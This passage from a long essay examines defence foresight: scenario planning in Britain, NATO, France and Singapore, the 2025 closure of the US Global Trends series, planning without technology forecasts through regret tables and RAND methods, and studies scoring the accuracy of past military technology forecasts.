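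Minnich (2025), who discussed the seventh edition of Britain's Global Strategic Trends with two members of the Ministry of Defence's futures team, presents its five fictitious "worlds" as the main advance on earlier editions. Separate worlds are more useful than a list of trends for testing a plan, because trends can pull in different directions and a reader may notice only the convenient ones. There is no well-known public case of the ministry dropping a planned purchase because it failed in one of the worlds.

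In its *Strategic Foresight Analysis* (2024), NATO Allied Command Transformation assumed that the present attitudes of the alliance's competitors would last, and called the study "decidedly risk-oriented". The planners could have left this open, though their choice is understandable after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. However, a plan built on the assumption can't be tested against a Russia that changes course under a new leader, or a China that falls out with Moscow.

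The same narrowing happened at a foresight conference that NATO Allied Command Transformation helped to run in Rome in October 2025, with more than 220 participants. The preparatory papers for one session described four futures for the great powers: cooperation, collusion between China and Russia, competition and open conflict. Participants mostly discussed the last three. A closing panel warned that NATO risked focusing too much on a single scenario, large-scale conventional war, and conceded that drones in Ukraine had caught the alliance unprepared even though it had watched them spread for years. NATO's foresight work feeds into a study of future warfare, which in turn informs the alliance's defence planning. The panel on how the study informs that planning was classified, so outsiders can't tell whether the scenarios change what NATO asks its members to buy.

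From 2019, France's defence ministry paid about ten science-fiction writers and illustrators to work with officers and scientists and imagine threats that military planners might miss. One published story concerned a nation of pirates living at sea. The ministry kept some of the others secret, and it has not publicly linked a purchase to any of the stories.

Fiction can loosen habits of thought, but its record of prediction is hard to measure. The National Academies committee listed novels and films that anticipated later weapons, and admitted that it had picked them with hindsight. Its list also includes a failure. In 2012 the American military began work on an armoured suit with functions like those in the film *Iron Man*, and cancelled it in 2019 because it was not technically feasible.

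Singapore links scenarios to budgets most closely. Its defence ministry took up scenario planning in the 1980s, and the government later extended the method to other ministries. Since 1997 officials have written national scenarios every few years, and ministries draw on them in the plans behind their budget requests. One of the 1997 scenarios, "Hotel Singapore", described a country whose citizens treated it as a place to stay while business was good.

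Tying scenarios to the budget gives them a deadline and a reader, which most foresight reports lack. It also gives ministries a reason to argue for scenarios that suit their spending, as the American services did. It didn't fix the method's blind spots, which were one reason Singapore built its horizon-scanning system.

### The end of Global Trends

The National Intelligence Council, which brings together analysts from across the American intelligence agencies, seems to have produced Global Trends by custom alone, without a mandate. It published seven editions, and its small Strategic Futures Group was responsible for the later work. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, described the series as a framework to help each new administration write its strategy, not as a prediction. The series had at least one documented use, when the 2008 edition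 supplied the starting scenarios for the agencies' review of what they would need by 2025.

In August 2025 the director, Tulsi Gabbard, closed the Strategic Futures Group and cancelled that year's edition, which the group's staff had already drafted. In a fact sheet, ODNI claimed that "elements of the Intelligence Community's deep state" had used the group to push a partisan agenda. It said Gabbard's team had reviewed the draft and found that it broke professional standards of analysis to promote an agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities".

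Former officials gave the New York Times a different explanation, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. They said the report's findings on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the series had ever pursued a political agenda. Paul Pillar, a former senior CIA analyst, argued in The National Interest's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future* that few intelligence products were further from current policy disputes. The reports looked 15 to 20 years ahead and described problems without recommending solutions.

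Nobody outside government can check whether the draft broke professional standards, because ODNI has not released it and the fact sheet contains no example. The claim about climate is also hard to verify, since it comes from unnamed former officials. But ODNI's own wording partly supports the critics, because conflict with a president's priorities is not an analytical fault, and a long-range report that could never conflict with them would be of little use to a president. Saving money does not seem to have been the main reason for the closure, since the fact sheet lists savings for several other closures but not for this one.

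In the same reorganisation, Gabbard told IARPA, the research agency that had funded the FUSE software, to work on near-term gaps instead of long-term concepts that might not prove relevant. American intelligence lost its main public long-range report at the same time.

Congress had to pass a law to end the Quadrennial Defense Review, but one official could end Global Trends with an announcement. Restarting Global Trends will take longer, because the group used to draft each edition over many months under one president so that it was ready early in the next term. By October 2026 Gabbard had left office, and Intelligence Online's *L'analyse se réorganise dans une ODNI en perte de vitesse* (2026) reported that ODNI's head of analysis, Trent Maul, was gaining responsibilities while relations with the CIA and the White House remained tense. There has been no public sign of a new edition. To have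 one ready for the president who takes office in January 2029, ODNI would probably need a new team at work by early 2028.

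## Why do some planning documents decline to predict technology?

Global Trends states that it does not predict the future, and defence planning documents often carry similar disclaimers. The disclaimer can be honest, because long-range forecasts often fail. It can also help officials avoid admitting that their budget already relies on a guess.

Technology agnosticism is planners' choice not to commit, in a planning document, to which technologies will matter, when, or with what effect. Planners can be agnostic about one of these and not the others. For example, a planner may be sure that drones will keep getting cheaper but not know when they will reliably pick out targets without a pilot, or whether such drones would help attackers more than defenders.

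### What the documents leave open

The Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2001) is a well-known American example. Officials had largely finished it before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it is dated 30 September. In the foreword, the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, wrote, "We can be clear about trends, but uncertain about events."

The review identified sensors, information processing and precision guidance as fast-advancing technologies, and said military competition could develop in space and cyberspace. But it said it was "unlikely that the United States will be able accurately to predict" how well other states would exploit these advances, or how quickly rivals would acquire ballistic missiles. It was confident about what long-range precision weapons could do for American forces, but much less sure what new technology would do for anyone else.

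The review also made capabilities-based planning official policy. This means choosing forces for a range of possible opponents and methods instead of one predicted threat. During the Cold War the Pentagon measured most investments against a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, on the theory that forces able to win there could handle anything smaller. By the 1990s it was planning mainly for two regional wars, one in Northeast Asia and one in Southwest Asia. A planner working from those threats might ask how many aircraft it would take to stop a North Korean tank advance. Under the new approach, the planner would ask what American forces need to fight any enemy that can hit their ports and airfields with missiles.

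Capabilities-based planning is more agnostic about opponents than about technology. The Department of Defense argued that nobody could know who would threaten American interests decades later, but that planners could anticipate the capabilities an adversary might use. This shifted the forecast from countries to weapons. Errors about weapons became more serious as a result, because planners no longer had a detailed study of one country's forces to check their forecasts against.

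The 2021 edition of the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends* states that its goal is "not to offer a specific prediction of the world in 2040", but it lists technology with population, the environment and economics as forces it can project with reasonable confidence. It is less certain about how people and governments will respond, and uses five scenarios to cover the possibilities.

Planners can safely treat population as given, but not technology. The document came out in March 2021, only 20 months before the release of ChatGPT, which surprised British government scientists.

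Britain's Ministry of Defence describes five invented worlds in the 2024 edition of Global Strategic Trends. It does not choose one as the likely future, but it treats technological advance as a force that planners must reckon with in any of them.

### The case for expecting forecasts to fail

*Driving in the Dark* (Danzig, 2011) sets out ten propositions about prediction and national security. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, wrote it with support from DARPA. The first five propositions explain why officials keep making predictions that fail. Danzig argues that people habitually make predictions and always want more of them than anyone can supply. He finds the habit especially strong in the Pentagon and considers long-term security too complex to forecast. In his view, planning for several scenarios is good practice but doesn't prevent failure.

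Danzig's other five propositions are remedies. He wants the Pentagon to make decisions faster but postpone some, build factories that can switch products, favour adaptable equipment, build more equipment for short-term use, and let different designs compete.

His point about demand explains much of what goes wrong in intelligence work. If analysts tell a national security adviser that a country will probably build nuclear weapons, the adviser asks when, how many, how reliable they will be and whether they will fit on a missile. Each good answer prompts a harder question, until the analysts are guessing. Sherman Kent was in this position when he reluctantly gave figures for Soviet missiles.

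Danzig illustrates the difficulty of prediction with the American stock market, where few professionals beat the average for long despite excellent data and strong incentives. He asks how defence planners can succeed if these investors fail. The comparison is weaker than it looks. Beating the market is hard partly because prices already include other investors' forecasts, so an investor can predict a company's growth correctly and still make no extra money. A defence planner's forecast only has to be right, even if everyone else has made the same one.

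Danzig's argument about timing is stronger. The historian Niall Ferguson found no significant drop in bond prices in the weeks after the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. Europeans had discussed a great war for decades, but investors did not see that it was about to start. Bobby W., a CIA analyst, doubted that anyone can say when a trend will break, but thinks analysts can describe the conditions that make a break more likely.

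Much of the evidence for unpredictability concerns politics. In *Planning for Uncertainty*, a chapter of *Rumsfeld's Rules*, Rumsfeld recalls sending President Bush a memo by Lin Wells, a Pentagon official, on how unpredictable relations between great powers had been. Danzig quotes a similar list from a later military study, which begins with a British strategist who worries about France in 1900. By 1910 Britain is allied with France against Germany, and by 1920 it is in a naval race with the United States and Japan. The list is a good argument against building a force for one enemy. But alliances can reverse in a few years, while most weapons take longer to develop, and Kott and Perconti's scoring of old forecasts suggests that military technology is much easier to predict.

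The strategist Colin Gray took a more absolute position. In a body of work that includes *Defense Planning for National Security* (2014), he argued that planners can have no evidence about the future because it hasn't happened. He thought they should learn from history and aim for the choices they would regret least. Fitzsimmons (2018), in *Challenges in Using Scenario Planning for Defense Strategy*, notes that Gray and Lawrence Freedman, another leading scholar of strategy, agreed that predictions of future war are usually wrong.

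Gray was right that nobody has data from 2040, but it is already fairly certain that many of today's ships will still be in service then and that the horizon will still hide low-flying aircraft from ground radar.

### Designing for what nobody can predict

Danzig's remedies work best when planners stop forecasting what is hardest to predict but keep forecasting something easier. His example is detecting biological attacks. American detectors tested the air for a short list of known germs, but biologists are learning to alter germs or make new ones, so an attacker may use one that isn't on the list.

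Danzig suggests testing people instead. Laboratories would analyse blood from police officers and firefighters as they came off shift and learn what results are normal. A single odd result would mean little, but many at once would suggest an attack, and location records from patrol cars and fire engines would show where it happened. The designers would not need to predict which germ an attacker would choose, only that it would make people ill, as any such attack must.

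Planners cannot be sure where a vehicle will fight. The M-1 tank is excellent against other tanks on the plains of Germany, but Danzig points out that it is too heavy for most bridges in the developing world. He prefers equipment like the B-52 bomber, a large flying box that crews have used for weapons and missions its designers never imagined. But the B-52 could not do the F-22 fighter's job, and a ministry that buys only adaptable equipment may lose to an enemy that correctly predicted the war it would fight and specialised for it.

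Researchers at RAND have developed more formal methods for planning under deep uncertainty. In a 2012 review of RAND's work for national security, Paul Davis defines deep uncertainty as not knowing with confidence how a system works, how likely the outcomes are or how to value them. One of the methods, assumption-based planning, came out of work for the US Army's leaders. Reviewers take a finished plan and list the assumptions it depends on, including the unstated ones. They ask which could fail, then choose "signposts", early signs that an assumption is failing.

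This method would have suited Australia's old assumption that it would have ten years' warning before a major attack. Critics might have asked how quickly a rival could build enough long-range missiles to threaten northern bases. If the answer was five years, they could have named the first new launch sites as a signpost and decided in advance what Australia would buy when they appeared, without forecasting whether the rival would build the missiles. The method's weakness is that critics may not notice the most dangerous assumptions, which are often those that everyone shares.

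RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a more mathematical method called robust decision making. Analysts and decision-makers first agree on the options and goals. A computer then runs a plan through many possible futures, and analysts search the results for the conditions in which the plan fails. They compare ways of fixing it and repeat the process until they have one that does reasonably well in most futures.

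In a study of water supply described in the 2012 review, three-quarters of the failures fell into two groups. In one, the population grew fast and people saved little water on their own. In the other, growth was slow and people saved plenty, so the plan wasted money. Officials needed to know which combinations to watch for, and they could learn that without a population forecast. Three RAND researchers wrote in Scientific American that companies such as Volvo had used their techniques.

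A computer can only vary what its programmers put in the model. A model of an attack on a fuel depot might test every number of drones from 10 to 10,000 and still miss an enemy who uses drones to mine the roads so that no fuel gets out. Disruptive technologies often make new tactics like this possible, so robust methods handle unknown quantities better than unknown kinds of attack.

### Choosing without a forecast

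Suppose a rival is developing a new missile that may or may not work, and a ministry has to decide whether to build a counter-weapon. Building it now costs $10 billion whether or not the missile works. Waiting costs nothing if the missile fails but $30 billion if it works, because the ministry then has to rush the counter-weapon and accept losses in the meantime. The ministry can also hedge by spending $3 billion on a prototype and factory tools, then another $11 billion if the missile works.

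Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have in the same future. If the missile succeeds, committing is best and costs $10 billion. Hedging costs $14 billion, so its regret is $4 billion. If the missile fails, waiting is best, and hedging has a regret of $3 billion.

| Billions of dollars | Cost if the missile succeeds | Cost if it fails | Regret if it succeeds | Regret if it fails | Greatest regret |
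|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Commit now** | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| **Wait** | 30 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| **Hedge** | 14 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

A planner who wants the smallest possible regret chooses to hedge, without any estimate of whether the missile will work.

An estimate could still change the decision. If *p* is the chance that the missile succeeds, the average cost in billions of dollars is 10 for committing, 30*p* for waiting, and 14*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 11*p*, for hedging. Waiting is cheapest when *p* is below 3/19, or about 16 per cent, committing is cheapest when *p* is above 7/11, or about 64 per cent, and hedging is cheapest in between. At 50 per cent, hedging costs $8.5 billion on average, compared with $10 billion for committing and $15 billion for waiting.

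The forecast can therefore be very rough. If an analyst can say only that the chance is between a quarter and a half, the ministry still knows it should hedge. But hedging against a missile with a 5 per cent chance of working costs about $3.6 billion on average, compared with $1.5 billion for waiting. A ministry that hedged against 20 such threats would waste about $41 billion.

Other rules that avoid probabilities can give different answers. A planner who wants the best result in the worst case would commit even if the missile had one chance in a thousand, because committing never costs more than $10 billion. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, an article on decisions where nobody can assign odds, warns that always guarding against the worst case can be very expensive and create new risks.

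The regret rule is also flawed because an option the ministry would reject can change which of the other options the rule favours. Suppose an ally offers a joint programme that would cost the ministry $2 billion if the missile succeeds and $25 billion if it fails. The ministry would turn this down, since its regret could reach $25 billion. But the offer lowers the best possible cost if the missile succeeds to $2 billion, which raises hedging's greatest regret from $4 billion to $12 billion. Committing's greatest regret stays at $10 billion, so the rule now favours committing.

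The costs in the table are forecasts too. The $30 billion figure depends on an estimate of the missile's military effect, and the $14 billion figure depends on the hedge being ready in time. If the missile arrives early and hedging costs $22 billion, the greatest regret from hedging rises to $12 billion, and committing becomes the better choice. The ministry can use this calculation without predicting whether the technology will mature, but it still has to estimate how much harm the technology would do and how much warning there will be.

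### Reasons inside the bureaucracy

Officials may also be vague about technology for reasons that have little to do with how much they can predict. Four explanations are common, and the public evidence is stronger for some than for others.

One reason is the need for agreement among the armed services, which avoid analyses that might threaten their own forces. The 2012 RAND review also warns analysts against narrowing the range of possibilities just to avoid controversy, and notes that clients' representatives sometimes resist work that goes beyond standard cases. Officials may choose vague language about technology because every service can sign it, but this is an inference. It fits the 2001 review, which promised a major change in planning but found that the existing force could generally carry out the new strategy with moderate risk. GAO noted that this finding was provisional because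 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted more analysis.

Officials may also want to avoid blame. Bobby W. repeats an old complaint among analysts that they get the blame for intelligence failures while policymakers take credit for successes. He urges analysts to tell their readers plainly that some events they judged unlikely will happen, which is good advice that also protects analysts from blame.

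The CIA has a professional reason for giving several possible outcomes. In 1983 a panel set up by its director, William Casey, studied estimates written before major surprises and found that the worst errors came from forecasts of a single outcome based on the prevailing wisdom. Officials may also write vaguely to escape blame, but this is an inference, because no public record shows them doing so in a particular document.

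Secrecy keeps some technology out of public documents. The F-117 stealth aircraft entered service in 1983, but the Pentagon did not acknowledge it until 1988, so no public plan written in between could discuss what it would do. More recently, NATO has put equipment recommendations in a separate classified volume. When a public passage is vague, outsiders can only infer whether the planners have a definite forecast they are keeping secret or no forecast at all.

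The last explanation is that leaders want to be free to move money, but the evidence for this is mixed. Danzig argues that admitting uncertainty weakens an official's claim on the budget, and that colleagues become suspicious of anyone who questions an agreed forecast. Both pressures would push officials towards confident predictions. The motive may depend on the official's job, since an officer defending a tank programme benefits from certainty about tank battles, while a defence secretary who wants to cut that programme benefits from uncertainty. Rumsfeld asked in the foreword to the 2001 review for the freedom to manage the department effectively, and in 2002 he cancelled the Army's Crusader, a heavy howitzer. The link between these actions and the review's language about uncertainty is an inference.

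### The objection that uncertainty protects hunches

Michael Fitzsimmons, then a defence analyst in Washington, criticised this way of thinking in the journal Survival in 2006. He accepted that planners should recognise uncertainty, but thought they could overemphasise it. When analysis is thin, leaders fill the gap with what they already believe. A leader who distrusts all prediction has little to work with except worst cases and personal convictions. These may be right, but nobody has tested them, and the organisation that has to carry out the decision may not understand it.

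Rumsfeld's Pentagon gives some support to the objection that leaders can be unsure who the enemy will be and still have a strong, untested forecast about how to win. Its leaders professed great uncertainty about future enemies but were fairly confident that precision weapons, good sensors and fast-moving forces would suit most wars. *Threats or Capabilities?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, recounts that capabilities-based planning drew critics for eight years, and that the most damaging criticism came from supporters of ground forces during the long wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

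A related objection is that every budget contains a forecast. The 2001 review listed 12 aircraft carriers, 10 active Army divisions and 46 active fighter squadrons as the starting point for a changed force. A planner who expected the next wars to look much like the last ones would keep most of that force. An official who keeps it while declining to predict is making the same forecast without writing it down for others to challenge.

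Expecting surprise also does little good if the organisation can't react to it. In the 2001 foreword, Rumsfeld told planners to make quick adaptation to surprise a condition of their work. By 2004 or 2005, American forces in Iraq had met all the main types of roadside bomb. These bombs caused 50 to 80 per cent of American deaths there from summer 2005 to spring 2008. Yet Danzig records that the Pentagon took more than two years to act on a request for heavily armoured vehicles designed to survive them.

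Defenders of agnosticism have a good reply to Fitzsimmons. Danzig wants officials to keep forecasting and to improve their forecasts, but also to plan for the forecasts to fail. RAND's methods require more analysis than a single prediction does, because analysts have to write down and test each assumption. Davis himself criticises early capabilities-based planning, in which officials refused to discuss particular adversaries and often never chose what to cut, though he thinks the Pentagon later did better. Fitzsimmons's objection therefore applies mainly to leaders who use uncertainty as a reason to skip the analysis.

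The reply works less well against the point about budgets, because Danzig's remedies also depend on forecasts. Buying vehicles to last 10 years instead of 30 makes sense only if technology or the battlefield changes quickly and factories can still produce replacements. These are reasonable bets, but they can be wrong. A ministry that bought short-lived ships and then had its budget cut could end up with very few.

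Agnosticism is useful when officials are specific about what they don't know and what they will do about it. They should state whether they are unsure about direction, timing or military effect, since each calls for different preparation. If they know the direction but not the timing, they can pay for a prototype and watch for signposts. If they don't know the direction, flexible equipment and competing designs make more sense. They should also name the event that would change the plan and the official who would act on it. Agnostic planners deliberately give up some or all of the first three parts of the four-part test, so readers should judge them mainly on the fourth, whether a decision followed.

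The ministry in the missile example could write in a few sentences that it does not know whether the rival's missile will work, that it will spend $3 billion on a counter-weapon anyway, and that a successful flight test will release the other $11 billion. Another ministry might write that it will monitor developments closely, and spend nothing. That ministry has chosen to wait, which on these figures makes sense only if the missile has less than about a 16 per cent chance of working.

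## How accurate have long-range forecasts of military technology been?

A ministry hedging against a rival's missile needs only a rough estimate of whether the missile will work, but even a rough estimate can be badly wrong. Few researchers have checked how many old technology forecasts came true. For forecasts made more than ten years ahead, the share they found to be correct ranges from 14 to 76 per cent, and different scoring rules explain much of the gap.

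### Forecasts for 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, looked for works published between 1990 and 2000 that described warfare in 2020. Perconti then directed the Army laboratory where Kott worked. They chose five: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, the findings of an Army study group, and an adventure novel by the Army intelligence officer Ralph Peters.

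From these they drew 81 statements, nearly all relevant to ground warfare. They left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and anything too vague or too secret to check. They also removed caveats, so a claim that a system was possible if research went well became a prediction that it would exist by 2020.

Ten senior Army scientists then judged the statements in their own fields, with at least four judging each statement. A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, a complete system anywhere in the world had passed its qualifying tests, was on sale, or was in use, even as an experiment. The scientists could give partial credit. Where they disagreed, Kott and Perconti took the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best.

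The average score was 0.76, which is where the 76 per cent comes from. Other definitions of accuracy give slightly different results. Sixty-six of the 81 statements, or 81 per cent, were at least half true, and 59, or 73 per cent, were more than half true. Kott and Perconti also counted 72 statements, or 89 per cent, that had identified a direction of research that was still active and had made significant progress. This test is very lenient, because a forecast can pass it even if the weapon it describes is still unfinished after 30 years of work.

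Some kinds of technology were much easier to forecast than others.

| Kind of technology | Average score |
|---|---|
| **Sensing and collecting information** | 0.95 |
| **Cyber and electronic warfare** | 0.94 |
| **Command and control** | 0.81 |
| **Weapons for targets out of sight** | 0.75 |
| **Protection** | 0.67 |
| **Vehicles and aircraft** | 0.66 |
| **Weapons for targets in direct view** | 0.50 |

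The 38 statements in the top three rows averaged 0.87, and the 43 in the other four averaged 0.65. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But the bottom row's score is partly a product of how the list was built, because four of its nine statements form two contradictory pairs, and at most one forecast in each pair could be true. In one pair, Peters forecast an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while O'Hanlon forecast that no ground vehicle or aircraft would have one. The other pair concerns lasers. An official who read all five works in 2000 would have found the experts contradicting each other on two of the most ambitious weapons.

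### Problems with the 76 per cent

Some of the statements were easy, such as that armies would use computers widely on the battlefield and that tanks would be no lighter than in the 1990s. Others described things that already existed, which could count as successes because the rule required only that a system exist by 2020. For example, the list includes a laser-guided tank munition, but Soviet tanks had been able to fire laser-guided missiles from their main guns since the 1980s.

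It is therefore hard to know how impressive 76 per cent is. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed studies of this kind and complained that almost none can compare the forecasts with a simple alternative, such as a poll of educated people or a trend line. Kott and Perconti could have compared the forecasts with a prediction that every Army research project in 1995 would produce a working system by 2020. They made no such comparison, and that prediction might have been nearly as accurate.

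Vagueness was a smaller problem, but it remained. Most of the assessors gave half marks to the forecast that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors. The V-22 Osprey has them and entered service in 2007, but it mainly carries troops, so the score probably depended on what each assessor meant by "combat". Kott and Perconti acknowledge that assessors had to guess what some forecasters meant, but they say the assessors agreed with one another more than might be expected, and 71 of the 81 statements ended up as simply true or false.

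None of the five works was an official estimate. Kott and Perconti argue that most forecasts 20 or 30 years ahead, even those about weapons, appear in open literature. This is only partly convincing, because net assessment offices also look that far ahead and classify most of what they write. Kott and Perconti's search did find the 1992 assessment of the military-technical revolution that Andrew Krepinevich wrote for the Pentagon's net assessment office. They called it prescient but excluded it because it gave no date.

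The search could also find only texts that had survived, and a book by a well-known analyst is more likely to survive than a poor briefing from 1994. Kott and Perconti recommend combining several forecasters so that one exceptionally good author doesn't determine the score, but this can't recover the lost briefings.

They regard their failure to count technologies the forecasters never mentioned as a more serious limitation. Suppose a forecaster names 20 technologies and 15 arrive, a score of 75 per cent. If 40 important technologies arrive in all, the forecaster has missed 25 and foreseen fewer than two in five. A ministry that wants to avoid surprise cares more about the 25 missed technologies than about the score.

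Of the four parts of the test, the 81 statements mostly cover the technology and the date. Kott and Perconti excluded the same forecasters' predictions about how armies would fight, although they thought many were very good. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, a paper for NATO's staff college in Rome, Kott and Perconti (2025) restated the accuracy as "76% or better" and concluded that such forecasts can inform the alliance's research decisions. The evidence supports using them to choose broad areas of research, but gives much less support for using them to decide which weapon to buy, or when.

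### The Army's own forecast

The Army had meanwhile commissioned an official forecast, STAR21 (Strategic Technologies for the Army of the Twenty-First Century), which a National Research Council committee finished in 1992. Its main technology section looked about 15 years ahead. For *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21*, Lyons, Chait and Willcox (2008) asked the Army's most senior scientists to sort topics into those the committee had got about right, overestimated, underestimated, got wrong or missed.

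The topics divided roughly evenly among four of the groups, with very few underestimates. The overall grade was a C. Excluding the missed topics, which the committee never forecast, only about a third of the predictions were about right.

The committee was right about the speed of computers, biological sensors and lightweight electronically steered antennas. It wrongly predicted that free-electron lasers would shoot down missiles and that soldiers would make computer chips close to the front. Its technology section missed the World Wide Web, the spread of cheap satellite-navigation receivers, very small drones and robots for dealing with roadside bombs. STAR21's separate volumes on weapon systems included some of these, so the study as a whole did a little better.

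Several of the biggest forecasting errors were in information technology, even though Kott and Perconti found it the easiest field to forecast. Forecasters in the 1990s were usually right when they predicted that sensors and networks would improve, but it was harder to foresee what people would do with them once they were cheap.

The scientists who graded STAR21 worked in Army laboratories, as did Kott and Perconti's assessors. Several told Lyons and his co-authors that such forecasts help them justify their research budgets. This gave them a reason to grade generously, but they still gave STAR21 a C.

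### Older forecasts and a stricter clock

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had worked at RAND, and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 per cent met that standard.

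The judges rated about 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communication as correct, but 50 per cent or less in each of the other eight fields, including defence. The best forecasts included business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasting to homes, while the worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosions for mining. Albright thinks the computer forecasts succeeded because capabilities were already rising steadily, and costs falling steadily, in 1967.

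Kott believes that weapons follow such trends too. He compared soldiers and weapons from medieval bowmen to modern tanks by the maximum kinetic energy each could direct at a target per unit of time and per unit of its own mass. Since the 1830s this measure has doubled about every 15 years. If that continues, a weapon that enters service 20 years from now should score about 2.5 times as high as today's (2^(20/15) ≈ 2.5). A weapons designer could use that figure to check a proposal that promises a tenfold increase. But Kott fitted the curve to weapons that already exist, so it has hardly been tested as a forecast.

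A Pentagon research office wanted a baseline for judging new forecasting methods, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). It commissioned a study of about 300 technology forecasts, which Fye and colleagues published in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). The study counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, so for a forecast made in 2000 for 2020, the technology had to arrive between 2014 and 2026.

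Under this rule, forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded 38 or 39 per cent of the time, and longer-range ones only 14 per cent. Fye and colleagues tested nine features of the forecasts, and only the time horizon and the method made a statistically significant difference. Methods based on numerical data were better at predicting when something would happen, while experts were better at predicting whether it would. Forecasts in government documents were harder to interpret than others but did about as well.

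Much of the contrast between Fye's results and Kott and Perconti's comes from how they scored timing. Kott and Perconti gave full marks to anything that arrived before 2020, however early. The laser-guided tank munition arrived decades too early to pass Fye's rule. Fye and colleagues also excluded as outliers any forecasts that looked more than 20 years ahead, so the 14 per cent doesn't describe the kind of long-range forecast that Kott and Perconti assessed.

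The finding about forecast length has not held up well either. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same rule to 435 forecasts of ten years or more, on subjects from population to technology. The success rate was 34 per cent at ten years, 33 per cent at 11 to 20 years and 36 per cent beyond that. For technology forecasts alone, it was 37 per cent.

Among the methods that Mullins could test on more than a handful of forecasts, trend analysis did best and expert opinion worst. But 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND study, an early use of the Delphi method, and that study may have been weak. It forecast that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, though the bazooka dated from 1942. The other expert forecast came from *Global Trends 2015*, which the National Intelligence Council published in 2000. It was the only forecast in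 that report that Mullins could check, and it had failed.

| | Forecasts scored | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kott and Perconti** | 81, for 2020 | A tested system exists by then | 76% |
| **Albright** | 100, for 2000 | Eight judges rate it good and timely | About 45% |
| **Lyons and colleagues** | 104 topics, for about 2007 | Senior Army scientists call it about right | About a quarter, counting missed topics |
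| **Fye and colleagues** | About 300 | It happens near the predicted date | 38–39% up to 10 years, 14% beyond |
| **Mullins** | 435, of 10 years or more | It happens near the predicted date | 35% |

The first row is somewhat reassuring for planners who want to know whether a named system will exist in 25 years, but the last two rows matter more for those who have to choose a delivery date.

### Scoring probabilities

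The wording of a forecast can leave unclear whether the forecaster was 55 or 95 per cent sure. In *The Year 2000*, Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, interprets this to mean that they expected about 90 to 95 per cent of the forecasts to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident. He concedes that the wording allows a milder reading.

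Forecasters avoid this ambiguity by giving a probability, which others can check with the Brier score. The scorer takes the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), squares it, and averages the results over many questions. For a forecast of 80 per cent:

- If the event happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- If it doesn't, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

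Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Some tournaments add the scores for both outcomes, which doubles every figure. Forecasters get the best average score by stating the probabilities they really believe.

IARPA ran a large forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015, in which university teams answered the same questions about world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. Tetlock later reported that the project beat the official control group by 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second. IARPA also funded SciCast, a market for forecasts about science and technology, until 2015.

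American intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on a classified network for about a decade, until 2020. Employees traded on the likelihood of events, and the prices served as forecasts. In 2018 Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner compared the market with the agencies' written reports on the same questions. The reports rarely gave numbers, so readers had to estimate the implied probabilities. The market was more accurate, though the reports might have done better if their writers had stated probabilities themselves.

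Britain launched a similar platform for officials, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. A year later The Economist reported that 1,300 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts. The government does not seem to have published their scores, so outsiders can't tell how accurate the forecasts were. It has also said little about the platform's later use.

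These results are weak evidence of how accurately people can forecast a weapon 20 years away. Muehlhauser points out that most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project looked one to six months ahead. Over a few months, a forecaster can do well by following the news closely and remembering that most things don't change. Short-range forecasters also learn from frequent results, while someone forecasting 2046 may retire before finding out whether they were right.

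Questions about short periods can also fail to separate good forecasters from bad ones. Suppose a new weapon has a 5 per cent chance of working in any given year, independent of other years, and one forecaster says 5 per cent while another says 2 per cent. On one-year questions their average Brier scores would be 0.0475 and 0.0484, so close that it would take thousands of questions to tell the forecasters apart. The chance that the weapon works within 20 years is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The second forecaster's figure implies only 33 per cent, which would earn an average score of about 0.33, worse than always saying 50 per cent.

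In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored predictions that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts reached further ahead on subjects where specialists had no advantage at short range.

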